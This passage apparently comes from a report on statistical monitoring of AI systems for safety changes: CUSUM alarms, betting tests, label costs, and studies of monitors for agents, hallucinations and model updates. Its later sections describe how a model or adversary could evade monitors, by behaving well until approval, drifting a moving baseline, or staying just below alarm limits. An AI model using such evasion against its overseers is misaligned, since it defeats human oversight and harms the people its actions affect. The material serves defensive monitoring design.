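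Another approach is to set the threshold from past runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors AI agents during individual tasks. It records the highest alarm score in each of a set of successful runs and chooses a threshold that few of those runs exceeded. This allows for any dependence within a run, as long as the runs are independent of each other. A company running a continuous service would need a long record of normal operation, because a million interactions are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms that should happen once per million.

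### Imperfect and late labels

An alarm also needs a person or system to decide which actions were unsafe. The classifier from the earlier example catches 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. When the unsafe rate rises from 1% to 5%, the share of flagged actions rises from 1.9% to 5.5%. The false flags obscure part of the change, and the detection delay increases from 335 interactions to about 610. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the delay increases from 3,530 interactions to about 7,400.

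Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured a similar loss in a system that tries to detect when a language model starts making things up. The system checks each token, a short piece of text, as the model produces it. By Lorden's formula, the available data contained enough information to detect the change with a delay of about 1.3 tokens, at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens on average, counting only the cases it caught promptly, which were fewer than a third. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information.

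The same work shows why the unit of a false-alarm rate matters. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, most accurate answers would trigger an alarm if false alarms came at random, because a typical answer had about 120 tokens. To limit false alarms to 1% of accurate answers, the rate per token would have to be about 100 times lower.

Human reviewers may label actions more accurately, but their work takes time. If labels arrive a week after the action, every alarm is at least a week late, however good the statistical rule is. Limited capacity also causes delay, since reviewers who label 500 randomly chosen actions a day need about 16 hours to label 335 and about a week to label 3,530.

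Detection can be slow when the signal is poor. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some users reported worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but the company found these reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. It began investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent, and found three infrastructure bugs.

In *Anthropic*, the software developer Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the company's engineers could inspect. Applying CUSUM to the number of complaints might have detected their increase sooner, but applying it to the evaluation scores would not have helped, because the scores did not reflect the problem.

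User reports were again important in spring 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says it traced a month of complaints about its coding tools to three separate changes, all fixed by April 20. Complaints are a useful signal because they come from ordinary use, but they also rise when a product gains users or attracts bad publicity. A company should at least divide complaints by active users before looking for a change.

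### Regular patterns and changes of unknown size

Normal changes in an agent's unsafe rate can set off false alarms. Suppose the rate is 1% on weekdays and 2% at weekends, because different people use the agent. The alarm for a rise from 1% to 5% will go off about once every 20,000 weekend interactions. At 10,000 interactions a day, that is one false alarm per weekend on average.

The company can avoid this by comparing each weekend with earlier weekends, or each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. But this requires several weeks of history, which a new model doesn't have. Comparing with a control group that still uses the old version, as in Netflix's rollouts, requires no history. The company could also update its estimate of the normal rate automatically, but then a slow deterioration can come to count as normal.

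In the weekend example, an alarm designed to detect a rise in the unsafe rate to 5% takes about 20,000 interactions to detect a permanent rise to 2%, compared with about 3,530 for an alarm designed for 2%. Designing for too small a change adds much less delay. The alarm designed for 2% detects a rise to 5% in about 550 interactions, compared with 335 for the alarm designed for 5%. A company that doesn't know how large a change to expect should therefore design its alarm for the smallest change that would matter.

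It could also avoid choosing a size. One method described by Xie, Zou and colleagues calculates at every step which size of change best fits the data. This requires more computation because there is usually no simple running total to update, so people often limit the calculation to recent readings. Another method averages the evidence over many possible sizes, much as the developer in the betting example split its money between two strategies.

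The normal rate may be uncertain as well. If it is 1.2% instead of 1%, the alarm designed for a rise from 1% to 5% gives false alarms about ten times as often. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) analyzes a CUSUM rule for cases like this. Among the before and after rates the user considers possible, the rule assumes the pair that makes a change hardest to detect. Here, the company would use 1.2% as the normal rate. That increases the delay for a rise to 5% from 335 interactions to about 405, which seems reasonable given how many false alarms it avoids.

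### Hundreds of signals at once

A large service may monitor hundreds of signals, covering different kinds of unsafe action, languages and customer groups. If 500 alarms each go off falsely once per million interactions, the company gets a false alarm every 2,000 interactions on average. At 10,000 interactions a day, that is five a day, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

To keep the total at one false alarm per million interactions, each alarm has to average 500 million interactions between false alarms. By Lorden's formula, the delay in detecting a rise from 1% to 5% is then 485 interactions, up from 335. The increase is modest if every alarm uses all of the traffic. But an alarm for one customer group uses only that group's data. If the group accounts for 1% of traffic, the service needs 48,500 interactions, or almost five days, to collect 485 from the group.

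Even so, separate alarms can be much faster than one alarm for the whole service. If the unsafe rate rises to 5% in that group alone, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.04%. Even a CUSUM rule designed for that exact rise, with its threshold set so that false alarms actually come once per million interactions, would need about 190,000 interactions, or 19 days, to detect it. The company can set up separate alarms only for groups it has defined in advance, so a problem in another small group of users could still go undetected for weeks.

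## How these monitors have performed on AI systems

Researchers have mostly tested sequential monitors for AI on recorded data rather than live traffic, often with changes they introduced deliberately. The results depend at least as much on the quality of the signal as on the rule that turns it into an alarm.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A regulator that has approved a model may want to know whether the company has since changed it. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this that only requires sending prompts to both versions. An automatic scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts how the two versions' scores differ and bets that the difference will continue. The test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm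 to 5%.

Researchers removed the safety training from three open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, even the versions closest to the original triggered the monitor's alarm in almost 80% of tests within 2,000 prompts, and versions that had changed more triggered it sooner. When the monitor compared a model's answers with other answers from the same model, it raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of tests within 4,000 prompts. In a separate test of translation quality, a much better translator replaced the original model, and the monitor detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

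An auditor can also set a tolerance so that harmless changes don't trigger the alarm. Richter and colleagues set one equal to the effect of changing how randomly the model picks its words. The test still flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that the team had trained on everyday language tasks. One of them, whose tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version that someone had tuned to refuse less.

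Because both models get the same prompts, a change in users cannot cause a false alarm. A scorer that is too strict also causes no false alarm if it is equally strict with both models. But a fixed set of prompts will not reveal new attacks that users discover. Richter and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is not designed to detect backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a rare trigger appears.

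### Tracking errors over time

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared a running average of errors with betting tests. They set a 10% limit on the error rate and allowed the betting tests a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In one experiment, they tested an image classifier on pictures unlike those it was trained on, raising the share of such pictures in steps of five percentage points. Another experiment used natural changes in satellite images of the same places over 16 years. The team trained a model on the first 11 years and tested it on the last five in chronological order.

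The betting tests kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to detect real changes. The running average followed the true error rate well, but it raised many false alarms because it triggered as soon as it exceeded 10%, with no margin for chance. If a model's true error rate is 9%, its average over 50 independent readings exceeds 10% about 29% of the time. The experiment is therefore evidence against averages without a safety margin, and weaker evidence against averages whose limit allows for chance.

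The betting tests do not restart from zero as CUSUM does, so a long run of good readings can delay the alarm after a change. Using only the most recent readings shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely.

Some changes in the data do no harm. If a hospital's patients become younger, a model that predicts the risk of sepsis may work as well as before, and an alarm would waste the staff's time. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed to avoid such alarms. It measures how surprising each outcome is given the model's prediction, ranks that surprise against past cases, and bets that surprising outcomes will continue. If the mix of patients changes, the monitor gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones.

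In simulated data, averaged over 20 runs, this monitor raised no alarm after a mild shift towards younger patients. It raised one when patients became much older than those in the training data, and when the link between age and risk changed. A second monitor, which tracks only the patients' characteristics, helps to find the cause. If only the first monitor raises an alarm, the mix of patients has probably stayed the same while the link between their characteristics and the disease has changed.

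Each observation can multiply the money in this betting scheme by at most 1.5, so with a 5% limit on false alarms, even the most extreme change takes at least eight observations to trigger an alarm. Prinster and colleagues also report that their method outperforms existing ones on real datasets. Early versions of their paper left out an assumption that the theory needs. They have since added it and say the experimental claims are unaffected.

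### A model update at a hospital

The test closest to a real deployment used notes from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts records of medical visits and clinicians edit them. The vendor updated the scribe's model on February 25, 2026, without saying what it had changed. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) collected 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. They then drew notes from both groups to build streams with a known time of change.

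Deciding in advance what to measure in a long text is hard, so their monitors learn from earlier notes what seems to have changed and bet that the next note will show the same difference. Each monitor uses 30 notes from before the change for comparison. One version looks for differences in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Another uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the clinician removed redundant sections. The team compared how long the monitors took to detect the change over a range of average times to a false alarm.

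On the hospital notes, all the monitors that learned detected changes substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. Learning also helped in two simulated tests. In one, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and the question-based monitor was fastest. A fixed monitor that the team had set to look for ambiance was surprisingly slow, apparently because a short description poorly predicts how a change will appear in an embedding. In the other test, which used bird photographs, a combination of embeddings and questions was fastest.

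The question-based monitor was slower on the hospital notes, probably because the update had changed their whole structure rather than one or two features. Hospital staff still found it more useful, because they could see from the questions what had changed. It cost $13.59 for a typical stream, or roughly five cents a note.

The update seems to have improved the scribe. Unneeded content was questioned, or removed by clinicians, in 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. An alarm for any change will also go off for improvements, so a person still has to judge whether the change is bad. Fewer edits could also mean that clinicians had started to trust the drafts too much, but many rheumatologists said the notes had become better organized and less cluttered, which makes an improvement more likely.

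### Detecting a false statement as it begins

Itkin looked for changes within a single answer, where the change is the first made-up token. The data were 2,700 recorded answers, in 943 of which human annotators had marked at least one made-up passage. For each token the detectors had 33 measurements, including how probable the model had considered it. By Itkin's estimate, these provide about 3.5 units of information per token, which gives the minimum delay of 1.3 tokens mentioned earlier. At the same rate of one false alarm per 100 accurate tokens, the real detectors were much slower:

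| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| More flexible score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Network that reads tokens in order, with a threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| The same network, with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The network with CUSUM was fastest but missed 76% of the 943 onsets. The flexible per-token score caught the most onsets, though more slowly. If a miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. A detector can look fast by catching only the easiest cases, so the difference between 11 and 31 tokens overstates the practical gain.

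Made-up passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm usually comes around the time the passage ends. The alarm could still prompt the system to check or withdraw the answer, but it would rarely stop the false statement from appearing.

Most of the gain in speed came from the more flexible score, which accounts for about 13 of the 19 tokens of delay separating the slowest and fastest detectors in the table. Adding up evidence over time accounts for another 4.5, and the remaining 1.9 could be chance. Itkin also tried CUSUM with a crude statistical model of the 33 measurements. Its delay was about 41 tokens, longer than that of the simple score with no accumulation.

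### Simple thresholds and sequential tests

Monitors for AI agents produced the clearest disagreement about whether accumulating evidence is worth the trouble. In E-valuator, a verifier model scores an agent's work after each step, and the method calculates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones. Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on recorded runs from six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs:

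| Rule | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Few companies would accept a 40% limit, but E-valuator also caught the most failures at stricter limits among the rules that stayed within them. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it halted failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps at a 30% limit, while the alternatives averaged at least 6.8.

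In the workshop paper *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with almost the same calibrated threshold. Their rule raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a cut-off, which they choose from labeled examples so that few safe answers ever score below it. On MATH, with solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B, their stricter threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the comparable version of E-valuator. The thresholds also raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through a solution.

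The monitors were then tested on harmful content. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the thresholds caught nearly all the harmful answers, more than any other monitor. On recorded conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, E-valuator caught the most. The thresholds were again faster on both. Another version of E-valuator, which relies directly on Ville's inequality, exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when that limit was 5% or 10%. The inequality requires exact probabilities, but E-valuator has to estimate them.

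### Why the studies disagree

The verifiers probably explain much of the difference. For the tool-using agents, Sadhuka and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to give a probability of success after each step. Language models often give round numbers, so many runs may have had the same lowest score. A threshold cannot separate such runs, which may be why its false alarm rate was only 12% when 40% was allowed. E-valuator can still separate them because it also uses the rest of their scores.

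The threshold did best on FineHarm, where the verifier was a model trained on that same dataset to spot harmful text token by token. For the provoked conversations, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and every monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced their mathematics verifier with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words, which take almost no extra computation to collect. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50% for every monitor. Earlier readings can add useful evidence when the signal is mediocre, whereas one bad reading from an excellent signal is enough to justify an alarm.

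Schirmer and colleagues also calculate delay only for the failures that a monitor catches. Suppose 100 runs of ten steps each fail. Monitor A catches 40 of them at step 4. Monitor B catches the same 40 at step 4 and another 40 at step 9. B's average delay is 6.5 steps and A's is 4, although B is not slower on any run. If a missed run counts as ten steps, the averages are 7.2 for B and 7.6 for A. Leaving out missed runs could make E-valuator look slower wherever it catches more failures, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the thresholds also caught failures earlier where both methods caught similar shares.

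The amount of labeled data also matters, because E-valuator has to learn a separate statistical model for each step, while a threshold is a single number. With few examples, errors in those models can cancel the benefit of using the full history.

All these tasks were also short. A monitor has little time to accumulate evidence in a run that ends after a dozen steps, and one serious mistake may decide the outcome. The results provide little information about how monitors would perform on a service whose unsafe rate rises slowly over several weeks, where accumulating evidence helps most.

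Whichever rule a company uses, it should set the false-alarm rate for the whole run, not for each step. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a related problem with PrefixGuard, a monitor tested on four sets of agent tasks. The monitor could rank bad runs above good ones well and still fail to give useful first alerts when false alarms had to be rare.

For short tasks, a calibrated threshold is a sensible starting point because it takes little compute and is easy to check. A company can then test on its own data whether a sequential method catches more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

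### The cost of reliable labels

These experiments had labels that would be hard to get in a live service. The mathematics problems had known answers, and annotators had already marked the made-up passages. Timans and colleagues gave their monitors the correct answer after every prediction. A company whose agent acts on customers' accounts usually has to pay someone to decide whether an action was safe.

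It needs some of those labels before monitoring can even start. E-valuator's threshold must hold with high confidence for the particular examples used to set it. Schirmer and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over many possible sets of examples. Using the settings from the E-valuator experiments, their formulas give these minimum numbers of labeled successful runs:

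| Limit on false alarms per run | High-confidence guarantee | Guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 116 | 19 |
| 1% | 765 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10,230 | 999 |

E-valuator sets its threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm when it has fewer examples than the high-confidence minimum. Labeling 10,230 runs at two minutes each would take 341 hours, and reviewing a long agent run takes much more than two minutes. The guarantees also assume that future runs resemble the labeled ones, so a new model version or a new group of users may require a new set of labeled runs.

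Once monitoring has started, a company can reduce the cost by letting a classifier check every action and using people to correct the classifier's mistakes. In the running example, with 10,000 actions a day and an unsafe rate of 1%, the classifier flags about 189 actions a day, of which 90 are really unsafe. If reviewers can label 500, they could check all 189 and spend the other 311 labels on a random sample of unflagged actions. The estimated unsafe rate is then

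$$\hat p = f\,\hat u_{\text{flagged}}+(1-f)\,\hat u_{\text{unflagged}}$$

where $f$ is the share of actions flagged and each $\hat u$ is the share that reviewers found unsafe in that group.

This estimate has a typical error of 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.44 if reviewers label 500 randomly chosen actions. Reviewers would have to label about 3,100 random actions a day to match it. Because reviewers check every flag, the estimate also solves the earlier problem of false flags doubling when users move on to new topics.

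The daily estimate still varies. On about 73% of days, the 311 unflagged actions sampled include no unsafe ones, and the estimate is about 0.9%. A single unsafe action raises it to about 1.2%. If the true rate stays the same, averaging over 30 days reduces the typical error to 0.03 percentage points, so a slow average suits expensive human labels well.

The unflagged sample is also the only protection against attacks that the classifier misses entirely. If such an attack made an extra 4% of actions unsafe, reviewers would find about 12 of them in the first day's sample. If it made only an extra 0.5% unsafe, they would find one or two a day, compared with one every three days before the attack. By Lorden's formula, CUSUM would take about four days to detect that change if it were set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 days, plus the time reviewers take to deliver their labels.

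## Manipulation that averaging does not stop

Averages and alarms work best against brief or abrupt manipulation. A patient adversary can behave well until the decision is final, change so gradually that the monitor treats the change as normal, or stay just below the limit. The adversary could be the model, a dishonest developer, or an outsider who can influence what the system does.

### Good behavior until approval

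Suppose a company tests an agent for 30 days, approves it and stops checking. An agent that behaves normally during the test and misbehaves afterwards is as likely to pass as a safe one, because the test results look the same. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates the cost. If the gate approves safe systems with probability at least $1-g$, and nobody inspects the next $H$ uses, a system that waits can cause expected excess harm of at least

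$$H(v-p)(1-g)$$

Let $p$ be the rate of harmful events in a safe system, and $v$ the rate in a system that has waited for approval and then started to misbehave. Each uninspected use after that adds $v-p$ harmful events on average, and the waiting system has at least a $1-g$ chance of passing the gate. Suppose the gate passes 95% of safe agents, and an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day raises its unsafe rate from 1% to 5% after approval. Over 30 uninspected days, the expected number of additional unsafe actions is at least 11,400, including the chance that the gate rejects the agent.

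The formula does not include the length of the window. A 90-day test forces the agent to behave well for longer, but the agent still passes as often as a safe one would. A longer test may even increase the harm slightly. If it reduces the share of safe agents that fail through bad luck from 5% to 1%, the waiting agent also passes more often, and the expected excess rises to 11,880. To halve the harm by changing the test alone, the company would have to reject more than half of all safe agents.

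Singh proves that this holds for every test, including tests that adapt to earlier results or make secret random choices, so choosing inspection days at random does not help here, although it does make hidden reviewers expensive. If the company will retire the model on a fixed date, a longer test reduces the harm by leaving less time for misbehavior, but it also shortens customers' use of a safe model by the same amount.

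The bound applies only if the adversary can tell when approval has come and can still cause harm afterwards. Approval must also be final, with no later inspection, and until then everything the evaluator can observe must look as it would for a safe system. An evaluator who can read a model's internal states might see a difference that does not show in its behavior, and the bound would then not apply. Hiding the moment of approval could also help in theory, but a model that suddenly starts serving thousands of customers can probably work out that it has been released. Evaluation awareness makes waiting easier, although a waiting model only has to recognize the end of testing, not each test.

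The result is a worst case and doesn't estimate how many models would wait. It also doesn't show that the original test was faulty. The test's error guarantee covers behavior during the test, and the company wrongly assumed that this behavior would continue.

### Permission that the developer can withdraw

The best defense is to keep monitoring the system after approval and withdraw permission if its record gets worse. Singh analyzes a monitor that works like the earlier betting test, with the bets reversed. The monitor splits its starting dollar among many unsafe rates above a reference rate $p_0$ and bets that the true rate is one of them. If the total reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars, the system permanently loses permission. The chance that this happens to a safe system is at most $\alpha$, which is 5% in the figures below.

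For at least eight uses, whatever the system does, the number of unsafe actions in excess of the reference rate cannot be more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\ln\frac{H}{\alpha}+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1$$

This is true even if the adversary can see the monitor's running total. To keep its permission, a system needs a record that a safe system could plausibly have produced by luck. The excess that luck can explain grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses, whereas if approval is final, the excess grows in proportion to use.

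The table compares the two for a reference rate of 1%. The last column comes from calculating the monitor's stopping point directly, because the general formula is loose at such low rates.

| Time after approval, at 10,000 actions a day | Expected excess with final approval, if the rate rises to 5% | Maximum excess with monitoring, by Singh's formula | Maximum excess with monitoring, calculated directly |
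|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11,400 | 2,460 | 255 |
| 120 days | 45,600 | 5,010 | 520 |
| 365 days | 138,700 | 8,850 | 930 |

An agent whose rate of unsafe actions jumped to 5% immediately after approval would lose permission after roughly 150 actions, having taken only about six more unsafe actions than normal. The maximum applies to an agent that stays much closer to 1%.

The monitor must bet on many rates, because Singh also proves that excess harm can grow in proportion to time if it bets on only one. For example, if the monitor bets only on 5%, an agent that settles at 1.5% has roughly a 90% chance of never losing permission, and it adds 1,500 unsafe actions a month for as long as it runs.

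The guarantee covers the total since approval, so earlier safe actions can offset later unsafe ones. After 100,000 actions with none unsafe, an agent could commit 1,000 unsafe actions in a row without triggering this monitor, because its overall rate would still be just under 1%. CUSUM restarts from zero and would react after about nine unsafe actions, so a company should run both.

If a safe agent's true rate is 0.5% and the company sets the reference at 1% to be cautious, an adversary can add 1,500 unsafe actions a month before any of them count as excess. The monitor also needs trustworthy labels, and withdrawing permission cannot undo harm that has already happened. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw permission, since anyone can keep a copy. The first bound applies in full to any unmonitored use of such a model.

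Continued monitoring already has some official support. Singh points to Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to set up monitoring after sale. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes an approach from Vassilev, the NIST scientist who argued against "one and done" security. In his approach, red teams constantly look for new attacks, developers update the guardrails after each discovery, and operators prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The updates matter because monitoring alone would leave a known attack open until enough people had used it to set off an alarm.

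### Slow drift and moving baselines

An alarm needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. A company that updates the baseline from recent data avoids false alarms when ordinary use changes, but an adversary can exploit these updates by making things worse a little at a time.

Suppose an agent's normal unsafe rate is 1%, and an alarm goes off if one day's rate is more than 0.5 percentage points above the baseline. The baseline is an exponentially weighted average that gives the latest day a weight of 1/30. An adversary who keeps each day's rate just inside the margin raises the baseline by about 0.017 points a day (0.5/30). After 240 days, the baseline has reached 5% without an alarm.

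Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed this kind of attack on detectors that flag anything too far from the mean of past data. Let $n$ be the number of readings in the baseline at the start, $i$ the number the adversary has since added, and $D$ the shift in the baseline as a multiple of the alarm margin. If the detector keeps a fixed amount of history, $D$ can grow as $i/n$. If it keeps all history, each new reading counts for less than the one before, and

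$$D\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

For the agent, starting with 30 days of history, these formulas give:

| Rise in the baseline | Days needed with recent history only | Days needed with all history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 30 | 52 |
| 1 point | 60 | 192 |
| 2 points | 120 | 1,608 (4.4 years) |
| 4 points | 240 | 89,400 (245 years) |

A plain 30-day mean would drift about twice as fast as the weighted average, because the early low readings drop out completely.

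Kloft and Laskov point out that keeping all history, though simple, defeats the purpose of updating the baseline. Suppose that after a year of normal operation, new customers with harder requests raise the agent's rate to 1.6%, which the company considers acceptable. If flagged days still count towards the baseline, alarms stop within a week with the weighted average and after 73 days with the all-history baseline. With a baseline that never changed, they would continue indefinitely.

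Experiments on computer networks suggest that gradual attacks are practical. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on a detector that learns normal traffic from the previous week. The detector missed 4% of attacks when its data were clean. An adversary who raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% for one week increased the miss rate to 24%. Raising traffic by only 5% a week for three weeks gave the adversary a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Antidote* (2009), by the same team, presents a defense for this detector.

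An adversary who controls only some of the data has much less power. If its share is $\nu$, each of its readings pulls the baseline away from normal, but the ordinary readings pull it back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The two balance at a shift of

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

As long as the detector keeps accepting ordinary readings, hostile users who supply 5% of the data could never move the average baseline by more than about 5% of the alarm margin, or 0.03 percentage points in this example. But if the baseline moves far enough, the detector may start rejecting ordinary readings as abnormal, and they would no longer pull the baseline back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest that the operator stop the updates and restore an earlier baseline when false alarms exceed a set limit.

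This cap helps against outsiders, but not when the model's own behavior is drifting, because the model affects 100% of the readings. The company then needs a reference that the model cannot move. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) includes a detector that averages recent errors and compares the result with a fixed baseline from before the drift. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly gives CUSUM a fixed reference level, to catch attacks on industrial sensor networks that are too gradual for a test of single readings. In the agent example, a CUSUM rule designed for a rise from a fixed 1% to 2% would detect the drift in about three days.

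To limit false alarms, a company can let people approve changes to the fixed baseline after checking why the rate moved. It can also keep a control group on the version it originally approved, as in Netflix's rollouts, and set a fixed absolute limit.

### Damage below the alarm limit

Even with a fixed baseline, an adversary who knows the limit can stay just below it. The share of attacks caught, which is the usual measure of a detector, is useless here because the adversary adjusts until that share is zero. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) instead proposes comparing the most damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time with the average time between false alarms.

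They used it to compare detectors that use only the current reading with detectors that have memory, such as CUSUM, which also use past readings. They tested both kinds on a room-sized water treatment plant, recorded data from a large US water utility, and a simulated power grid. At the same rate of false alarms, the detectors with memory limited the damage better in all three settings. The one exception was in the simulation, at thresholds so low that false alarms occurred every few seconds. Most of the earlier detectors the team surveyed had no memory.

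In one experiment, a water tank would overflow if its true level rose 0.3 meters above the reported level. With a single-reading detector, an attacker could spill a lot of water undetected unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A detector with memory prevented the spill with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That is still eight or nine false alarms a day, which may be acceptable in a staffed control room but would be a lot for a team monitoring an AI service.

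The textbook example from the discussion of alarms shows why memory helps. If the alarm checks each reading separately against a limit of three standard deviations, an adversary can hold every reading just below the limit and accumulate almost 90 standard deviations of excess over 30 readings. CUSUM, with a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.5, limits the adversary to 5 standard deviations plus 0.5 per reading, or 20 over the same 30 readings. Over 100 readings, the totals are 300 and 55. Yet CUSUM has slightly fewer false alarms. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculated how far an undetected attacker could push a system under each kind of detector and used the difference to measure the advantage of memory.

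Predicting normal behavior more accurately also leaves an attacker less room to manipulate a system undetected. Urbina and colleagues found that detectors did better when they used the relationship between two linked signals, provided that the attacker controlled only one. An AI company could check whether customer complaints rise while its classifier's flags stay level. But an attacker who controls all the sensors and the equipment can make every reading look normal while the system becomes unsafe, and no detector that relies on those readings will detect the attack.

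### The most harmful small change

For an adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible before an alarm, a larger change does more damage per day but is caught sooner. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) studied this trade-off for CUSUM in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. With an average of $\gamma$ readings between false alarms, the total damage is greatest when the size of the change is proportional to $1/\sqrt\gamma$, and the damage is then proportional to $\sqrt\gamma$.

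For an agent with a normal unsafe rate of 1% and one false alarm per million actions, combining their formulas for the small changes with the earlier estimates for the large ones gives:

| Unsafe rate after the change | Average actions before the alarm | Extra unsafe actions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 220 | 9 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 18 |
| 1.1% | 60,000 | 60 |
| 1.03% | 254,000 | 76 |
| 1.01% | 563,000 | 56 |

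The adversary does the most harm by choosing a rise of only 0.03 percentage points. These figures are optimistic for the company because they apply only if it has designed CUSUM for exactly the change the adversary chose. A company that doesn't know the size of the change would do worse.

Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds little delay in detecting a change of fixed size, but an adversary who responds by making a smaller change can do ten times as much damage before detection. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), by the same three researchers, proves that with such an adversary the delay can grow in direct proportion to $\gamma$ when readings are separate, such as daily scores. The alarm for a real attack then takes about as long to arrive as a false one. A company that expects deliberate attacks should therefore accept more false alarms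 than one that worries only about accidents.

### A cap on undetected harm

Averaging can still limit how much harm a persistent adversary does per day, provided that the company tightens the limit as it lengthens the window. With a fixed limit of 2% and a normal rate of 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 actions a day can add 100 unsafe ones every day without detection, whether the window is one day or 90. But a longer average varies less by chance, so the company can set its limit closer to 1% without causing more false alarms at each check. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single action's result and the window holds $N$ independent actions, a limit three standard errors above normal allows an average excess per action of

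$$\frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

For the same agent, that gives these figures:

| Window | Limit on the mean | Extra unsafe actions per day, sustained | Extra unsafe actions in one day, if the other days are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.30% | 30 | 30 |
| 7 days | 1.11% | 11 | 79 |
| 30 days | 1.05% | 5 | 163 |
| 90 days | 1.03% | 3 | 283 |

Lengthening the averaging window from one day to 30 reduces the sustained harm by more than 80%, but it also lets the adversary save up for a larger burst. A company can prevent that by using several windows at once. With all four limits in place, an adversary could add no more than 30 unsafe actions in any day and no more than 283 in any 90 days.

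Real limits would have to be looser, because conditions change from day to day and labels contain errors. The cap also treats all unsafe actions alike. Three extra a day may be tolerable if the agent issues small refunds to the wrong customers, but not if each one could expose someone's medical records. For actions that serious, the company needs to stop the first one, which an average cannot do.

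## Capability thresholds based on sustained trends

Some decisions depend on how fast AI is improving, which a single measurement can't show. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards once AI speeds up AI research has to compare several models over several months, and models keep improving while it waits for the trend to become clear.

### When the evidence comes in

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Each report covers the models the company had on a set date, at most 30 days before publication. If something important changes the day after that date and the next report comes out six months after the last, about seven months can pass before a Risk Report covers the change.

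Off-cycle updates shorten the wait for an analysis after a large jump in capability. The company has promised a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days after the company determines that the risks are significantly greater. Because the comparison is with publicly analyzed models, several small unreported steps add up towards an update. But the 30 days start when the company makes its determination, which may be long after the model became that capable.

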